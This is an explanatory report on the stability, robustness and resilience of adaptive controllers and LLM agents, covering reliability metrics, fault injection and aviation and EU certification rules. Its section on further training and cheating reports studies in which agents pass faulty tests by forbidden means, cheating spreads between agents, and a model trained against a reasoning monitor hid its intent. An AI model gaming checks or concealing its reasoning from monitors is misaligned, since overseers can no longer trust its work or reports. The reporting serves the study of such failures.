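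*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) takes the simpler approach of treating the language model's error as an outside disturbance. If the error is bounded and the plant is input-to-state stable, the plant's state stays bounded too, and a barrier-function filter can correct unsafe commands. This is the soundest of the proposals, because the state, the distance and the reference are all defined for the plant. But the guarantee doesn't cover whether the task is done correctly, so a robot arm may stay within its limits and still pick up the wrong object.

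Stability can also be studied in agents that only produce text and don't control a physical system. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, repeatedly fed a model's output back to it and tracked the embeddings. When the prompt asked for a paraphrase, successive texts grew more alike and settled into a cluster, which Tacheny calls an attractor. When it asked for a negation, no stable cluster formed. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference in convergence came from the prompt. Tacheny acknowledges that nobody can verify the conditions of classical stability theorems for such loops. Each loop repeated a single prompt, so the experiments don't show how an agent with tools and memory would behave.

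*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) measured how much an agent's plan changed with each revision. Over 217 runs, each change was typically 0.78 times as large as the one before, so ten rounds would shrink the changes to about 8 per cent of their original size. The paper offers this as evidence, but not proof, of an attractor. A true contraction would bring any two starting plans closer together, and shrinking changes within individual runs cannot establish this. The plans were also adversarial, so convergence would be a defect here.

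### Why identical prompts give different outputs

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible token, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same output, but in practice the output often varies.

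Rounding is part of the reason a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified varying batch sizes as the main cause, whereas many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. That size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see.

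An AI laboratory sent a large Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers made the order of additions in the model's calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

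This variation resembles the hidden switch in the previous section more than the coin, because an unrecorded input causes it. Eliminating it would leave other sources of variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can also change the output. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, are especially sensitive because an early rounding difference can grow into a different line of reasoning. Users of these models often cannot set the temperature, and the websites and databases an agent uses change between runs. Exact repeatability would not make an agent robust, because an agent that always answers one prompt correctly may fail when someone rewords it.

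### Twelve metrics of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked for measures shared by standards for aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. They arrived at four dimensions (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and defined twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1.

Four metrics measure consistency. If an agent succeeds in a fraction pₜ of its runs on task t, its outcome consistency over T tasks is

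C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. An agent that solves the same 60 of 100 tasks on every run therefore scores 1, while one that has a 60 per cent chance of solving each task scores 0.04 over many runs. With only five runs per task, the formula overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

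Two metrics compare an agent's actions in different runs. The first is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference in how often each type of action occurs. The second is 1 minus the average edit distance, the share of steps that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. The sequences "search, read, write" and "read, search, write" score 1 on the first metric but only 0.33 on the second. The last consistency metric is exp(−v), where v is the average ratio of the standard deviation to the mean for resources such as time and cost.

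The three robustness metrics share one formula:

R = min(accuracy under disturbance / normal accuracy, 1).

The disturbances are tool faults, changes in data and tool formats, and reworded instructions. The score is performance under disturbance divided by performance without it, so an agent that drops from 90 to 81 per cent scores 0.9, as does one that drops from 50 to 45 per cent.

Predictability concerns the confidence that an agent states after finishing a task. Calibration compares this confidence with the agent's actual success rate, discrimination measures whether the agent states higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails, and the Brier score combines the two. The safety metrics record how often an agent breaks rules and how severe the violations are. The group leaves safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that caused the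 worst possible harm in 1 per cent of tasks would still score 0.99 for safety.

The group tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 open-ended research tasks, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service. The group used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where possible.

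Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They chose similar types of action each time but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models scored near the maximum under tool faults and format changes, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Calibration improved in recent models, though all the agents were still overconfident on τ-bench.

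In late November 2026, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, from the same group, reported the same pattern and emphasised the gap between solving a task at least once in several attempts and solving it every time. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but has a 33 per cent chance of succeeding in all five.

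These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one harness, and another harness might change the ranking. A GPT-4o model judged the rule violations, so its errors affect the safety scores.

### Injected faults and recovery

Interpreting the near-perfect scores under tool faults requires knowing how the test produces those faults. It wraps each tool call in a program that simulates a fault with probability 0.2. Timeouts make up 30 per cent of the faults, server errors 25 per cent, rate limits 20 per cent and network failures 15 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent are incomplete, malformed or empty responses.

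In the published pseudocode, however, the wrapper itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only about 2 per cent of calls would return a fault to the agent. An agent that made ten calls per task would encounter no faults in about 81 per cent of its runs. If the actual program works this way, the high scores may be due more to the wrapper than to the agents.

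The metric also records only whether the task succeeded in the end, not how long the agent took to recover or what damage it did meanwhile. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes measuring "control lag", the number of steps between when an anomaly is detected and when a correction reaches the model. Chen and colleagues' recoverability and durability scores would also work here, with steps in place of seconds.

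Wang's experiments come closer to measuring whether an agent returns to its earlier state. A tool fault passes by itself, but Wang planted changes in the agent's own state and checked whether they still affected its behaviour ten turns later. In Llama-3.1-8B, with ten runs of each kind, planted preferences and instructions still affected every run, while the share of runs affected by a planted persona fell from 90 to 10 per cent. Llama also corrected planted false facts by itself, but two versions of Qwen2.5-coder did not. With so few runs the rates are imprecise, and a measured rate of 100 per cent is compatible with a true rate as low as 72 per cent. Still, the differences are large enough to show that recovery depends on both the disturbance and the model, so a single resilience score for an agent would be misleading.

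### Which metrics match the three criteria

| Measure | Nearest criterion | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Stability | Only resembles it: nobody applies a known departure, and an agent that always fails scores 1 |
| Consistency of actions | Stability | Only resembles it: there is a distance, but it does not show whether departures grow or die out |
| Consistency of resources | None | Measures variation in cost |
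| Robustness to format changes and rewording | Robustness | Matches, once someone fixes the set of changes and the required score |
| Robustness to tool faults | Robustness | Matches on the same terms, but says little about resilience because it does not time the recovery |
| Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | None | Help to decide when a person should take over |
| Rule violations and their severity | Staying in a safe set | Estimates how often and how badly an agent leaves the set |
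| Persistence of planted changes | Resilience | Matches, for a stated change and a stated number of turns |

### Agents that change between tests

Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, and developers may train agents further on the agents' own results. Training on a new task can overwrite earlier learning, including safe behaviour. Machine-learning researchers describe this problem as a trade-off between stability and plasticity. Stability here means keeping what the system has already learned, which differs from Lyapunov's definition, and plasticity means the ability to learn more. The three-equation example involves a similar choice between its original adaptive law, which never lowers the gain k, and leakage, which lets k decay.

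Further training can also spread unwanted behaviour. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites several studies in which models that learned to reward hack on some training tasks also did so on unrelated ones. It also describes a study in which developers trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but no longer revealed the intention in its reasoning. The monitor relied on a signal that could disappear, as did the X-15's gain changer.

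A score from before such a change may not apply afterwards. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models, Vaid found that behaviour can change a great deal even when the model's weights stay fixed. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code written specially for the tests and told the agent to report if the task was impossible. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if its code passed the faulty test by forbidden means.

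Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier code. When the record contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating only from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

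The accepted cheat can be treated as a disturbance, and a new problem with an empty record as the removal of that disturbance. A resilient agent would then return to its usual behaviour. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on the new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent respectively. Replacing the first agent's context with its notes therefore removed most of the effect.

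This interpretation is limited because the experiment included only one later problem, so it cannot show whether the effect would have faded by the third or fourth. The baseline of 32 per cent is also far from the behaviour the instructions required. Vaid considers two explanations, that the label acts as permission and that the record supplies a working method. Under the second, the agent may have learned a method without losing a disposition to follow rules.

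Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for the others. Only six agents in each network could see the planted cheater's code directly, so it does not explain all of the cheating. In a separate experiment, seeing honest teammates fail also led 14 per cent of agents to cheat. In networks that worked on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread may depend strongly on the task.

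Early correction worked best. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning from an honest agent and two after a second warning. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning. Results also depended on the model. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

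Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* examines cases from 2026, including one in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had posted on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been easier to influence than typical agents. It therefore remains uncertain how strong the spread was.

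### Statistical criteria or analogies

Rabanser and colleagues think measurement can come before a complete theory, as it did in software reliability engineering, which began with defect counts and only later developed formal models. They suggest pass criteria such as success in at least 95 per cent of runs, because agents' results vary randomly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that agent rankings also depend on the choice of tasks and judges. It recommends splitting the variation in scores into components to find out whether one agent is better in general or only on certain tasks.

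The objection is that terms such as "attractor" and "stability" are not useful for prediction without a model of the state. A Lyapunov function establishes stability for every starting state in a region, including untested ones, whereas a success rate applies only to conditions like those in the sample. An agent's memory can move the agent outside those conditions, as the rising gain did to the system in the three-equation example.

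The statistical position is convincing for robustness, which can be tested without a model of the state. The sampling bounds therefore apply to language-model agents too, as long as every test starts from the same memory. Resilience can also be assessed without a full state model, as the formula for the car leaving its lane shows.

The objection is stronger for stability, because a small departure has no agreed meaning for an agent that works on text. A tester could start two runs with slightly different prompts and measure at each step whether their actions diverge. The result would be useful, but it would not cover other prompts or larger changes. When an agent controls a physical plant, engineers can prove that the plant's state stays bounded if they can bound the effect of the agent's errors.

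## How standards and regulators use the three criteria

An airliner cannot carry an adaptive controller until an aviation authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), accepts the evidence that the controller is safe. The industry's main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and suits programs that do not change after testing.

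### Why DO-178C fits adaptive software badly

Under DO-178C, engineers turn a system's requirements into software requirements, then into more detailed ones, and finally into source code. They trace the code back to the requirements to make sure it does nothing unintended. They then test it against expected results and check that the tests exercise the program's whole structure. The engineers treat the original requirements as correct and complete.

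*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, explains why this process fails for adaptive systems. The parameters of such a system can take infinitely many values, even within a fixed range, so testers cannot show that the requirements hold for all of them. Testers also may not know the correct result of a test, because it depends on what the system has learned so far. A digital computer stores only finitely many values, but there are still too many to test. Two gains stored as 32-bit numbers have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and checking them all at a million per second would take more than 500,000 years.

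Testing is usually considered complete when it has run every line of code, but this check can miss instability. The three-equation controller has no branches, so a single test with k at 5 runs all of its code. With a at 1 and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the same code makes the loop unstable when k is 16.

In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a 2015 report for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues traced the difficulty of certifying adaptive systems to civil certification as a whole, which assumes that engineers can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. They sorted adaptive and intelligent algorithms into types and identified the certification gaps for each. Wilkinson and colleagues also thought adaptive systems too varied to assess together, so they checked one example, a flight controller that keeps learning on board, against each objective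 in DO-178C.

### Remedies in the FAA study

Wilkinson and colleagues would move much of the evidence from testing to mathematical analysis. Designers would first derive safety properties for the whole system, then show that these survive each step from requirements to code. The study sets five safety objectives:

| Objective | Ways to meet it |
|---|---|
| The adaptive algorithm is stable and converges | A Lyapunov proof with stated assumptions, and a maximum convergence time |
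| It stays stable and convergent in flight | Limits on inputs and learned parameters, and a monitor that triggers recovery |
| It controls the aircraft only when appropriate | Rules for engaging and disengaging it |
| Switching it on or off causes no dangerous jolt | A gradual fade between controllers |
| It does not adapt to noise or drift away from a good solution | A dead zone, and learning only when the data are informative |

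The last objective is necessary because the study defines stability as bounded-input, bounded-output stability. The three-equation example, with x as its output and no delay, meets that definition even while its gain drifts upwards.

Convergence time needs its own limit because a stable controller may still adapt too slowly, as the slowest design did in the parameter-jump example. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend choosing an adaptation rate that balances convergence time against stability. They also name L1 adaptive control as a design with proven properties, although critics dispute what its adaptation adds to a fixed controller.

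The study defines nondeterminism more narrowly than the National Research Council does: a system is nondeterministic only if random processes influence its future states. Under this definition, the example flight controller is deterministic, provided that the tester knows its complete starting state, including everything it has learned. A test is then repeatable in principle, but the tester still has just as many learned states to check.

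Wilkinson and colleagues identified two missing techniques: one to group learned states that behave alike into a small number of classes, and one to measure how many of the learned states the verification has covered. For the three-equation example with a at 1 and a delay of 0.1 seconds, three classes would be enough if k were frozen: unstable below 1, stable between 1 and 15.1, and unstable above 15.1. But an engineer needs the stability analysis to find these boundaries, and they move when a changes. The classes also do not cover a gain that changes during the test.

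Falling back on a simpler controller may not always be possible either. According to the study, if the adaptive law sets the controller's gains directly, designers may have no safe values to return to when adaptation fails. The case for certification then depends entirely on analysis done in advance.

Wilkinson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their approach required no major change to the regulatory framework. They may be right about the form of the rules, but this does not show that anyone could comply, because the two techniques they considered necessary did not exist.

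### Learned and learning systems

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls for different methods of assurance for "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, and "learning" AI, which adapts in its operating environment. The agency's reason, quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, is that learning systems may adapt in ways that degrade performance and weaken "their original safety profile".

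A fuel gauge described by Wilkinson and colleagues shows why a neural network that is fixed before flight is easier to certify than one that keeps learning. Fuel tanks have awkward shapes, so a conventional gauge looks up the fuel level in a very large table. Engineers at Goodrich and Barron Associates instead trained a neural network on data from a detailed model of the fuel system, then fixed its weights. They tested it on separate data and used mathematical analysis to bound its behaviour between the test points. Neither the test results nor the bounds would have stayed valid for long if the weights had kept changing in flight.

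AIA, the trade association of the US aerospace industry, also wants separate rules for the two kinds, and describes learned AI as fixed and deterministic. But the boundary is not always clear. A model that its developer retrains every month is a learned system after each update, although its users see it change. A fixed model can also perform worse as conditions change.

The FAA has not yet written detailed rules for learning systems based on the distinction. The roadmap acknowledges that industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI, and the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts in late September 2026. In a 2026 report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues propose assuring machine-learning systems through "Overarching Properties", an alternative to following a fixed list of development activities.

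### EASA and the joint industry standard

EASA covers both the trained model and how it was trained. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, argues that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. The agency expects developers to declare the conditions in which a system will operate. They must then show that the model performs well enough on new data and is robust in those conditions, with evidence for normal, abnormal and extreme cases.

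In machine learning, stability has two meanings that differ from its meaning in control engineering. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes in its training data produce a similar model, and a trained model is stable if small changes in its input produce similar outputs. Neither property guarantees a stable feedback loop. A controller with k fixed at 0.5 responds to similar inputs with similar outputs, but if a is 1, x still grows without limit. An applicant whose model controls a plant would therefore have to analyse the loop as well.

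EASA published its detailed specifications as NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, and they were still a proposal in September 2026. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to fit them into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's newest guidance, from 3 June 2026, was also a proposed issue.

The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main document, ARP6983 (SAE) or ED-324 (EUROCAE), covers equipment that uses machine learning. In August 2025, the two organizations were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). By late October 2026, the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. An analysis of the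 standard's gaps for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The page also describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which contradicts the AIA's description of trained models.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers many industries and uses both "robustness" and "resilience". According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Backup or fail-safe plans are one way the Act allows systems to achieve robustness.

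*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the Act never defines robustness. Nolte and colleagues read "as resilient as possible" as explaining what level of robustness is appropriate, so the Act in effect defines robustness by resilience. In meeting the requirement, developers may take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and some acceptable risk may remain. The paper also finds that the Act places accidental causes of failure under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers usually count resistance to both as robustness.

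Article 15 has a special rule for systems that keep learning in use. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a lending program that learns only from the loans it approved has no data on which rejected applicants would have repaid. Control engineers use feedback to correct errors, but the Act treats this kind as a hazard. The rule does not mention parameter drift or loss of stability, although the general duty to perform consistently could cover both.

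The Act does not specify how to measure consistency either. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in a score over time could count as consistency. But variance alone cannot distinguish fluctuation from decline, which is more worrying in an adaptive system. A system whose accuracy alternates between 92 and 88 per cent has the same variance as one that scores 92 per cent for the first half of its life and 88 per cent for the second.

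Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as education, employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

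The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aircraft indirectly. The European Commission must take them into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI that serves as a safety component. EASA's proposed specifications are meant to translate these requirements for aviation.

### One test under four texts

ISO/IEC 22989, an international vocabulary standard for AI, broadly defines robustness as maintaining performance in any circumstances and resilience as recovering quickly after an incident. The 2023 edition of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines resilience more widely, to include withstanding unexpected events and, where necessary, degrading safely.

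Suppose an insulin pump adjusts its doses as it learns how a patient responds. In a test, its glucose sensor starts to read 20 per cent too low, so the pump gives too little insulin and the patient's blood sugar rises above the target range. The pump then detects the fault and switches to a backup sensor, and blood sugar returns to the target range within two hours.

| Text | How the result counts |
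|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Robustness, if the design specification allowed a two-hour excursion, because the controller kept its designed performance despite an uncertainty |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Resilience, because performance fell and then recovered |
| NIST framework | Resilience, if the fault was unexpected |
| Article 15 | Resilience to a fault, and also robustness, because a backup produced it |

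If an attacker had altered the readings, the same blood-sugar record would count as evidence of cybersecurity under Article 15. A developer who wants to use one test for several regulators should therefore record the cause of the disturbance, whether the specification included it, how far performance fell and how long recovery took, since these details matter much more than the word in the report's title.

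### Who sets the threshold

Few of these texts set a number that a system must meet. The clearest exception is the US rules for large aircraft, which predate the current interest in AI. They require an aircraft disturbed from its trimmed speed, at which it flies steadily, to return to within a set percentage of that speed. Even these rules give no number for some oscillations, requiring only that they be "heavily damped", which Wilkinson and colleagues explain as dying away to a negligible size within about one cycle.

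| Text | Required level | Who chooses the number |
|---|---|---|
| US rules for large aircraft | Return to trimmed speed within a percentage | Regulator |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Limits on learned parameters and convergence time | Developer |
| EASA's framework | Adequate performance and robustness in declared conditions | Developer, with review by the authority |
| Article 15 | "Appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" | Developer, with help from future standards |
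| NIST framework | None | The organisation that uses it |

The argument for fixed thresholds is that, without them, developers can choose the measure that makes their system look best. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy under disturbance. By that measure, a system that falls from 50 to 45 per cent looks more robust than one that falls from 90 to 81 per cent, although the two would score equally on the ratio used in the Princeton tests of AI agents. Article 15 requires developers to declare their accuracy levels and the measures behind them, but does not require the same for robustness. Nolte and colleagues also cite the Commission's reason for regulating these qualities, which is that good developers would pursue them anyway but substandard ones need pressure to do so.

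The argument for letting developers set the threshold is that the systems have too little in common. Every large aircraft has a trimmed speed, but an insulin pump and a lending program have no such quantity in common. The acceptable amount of variation also depends on the use. EASA argues that evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system, and a single threshold could not allow for this.

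A regulator or standards body could combine the two approaches by fixing what to measure for each type of system, such as peak error, recovery time and delay margin for a flight controller. To leave room for different designs, the developer would propose the values, and the authority would approve them before testing began. For systems that keep learning, the authority would also have to decide how often to repeat the measurements.
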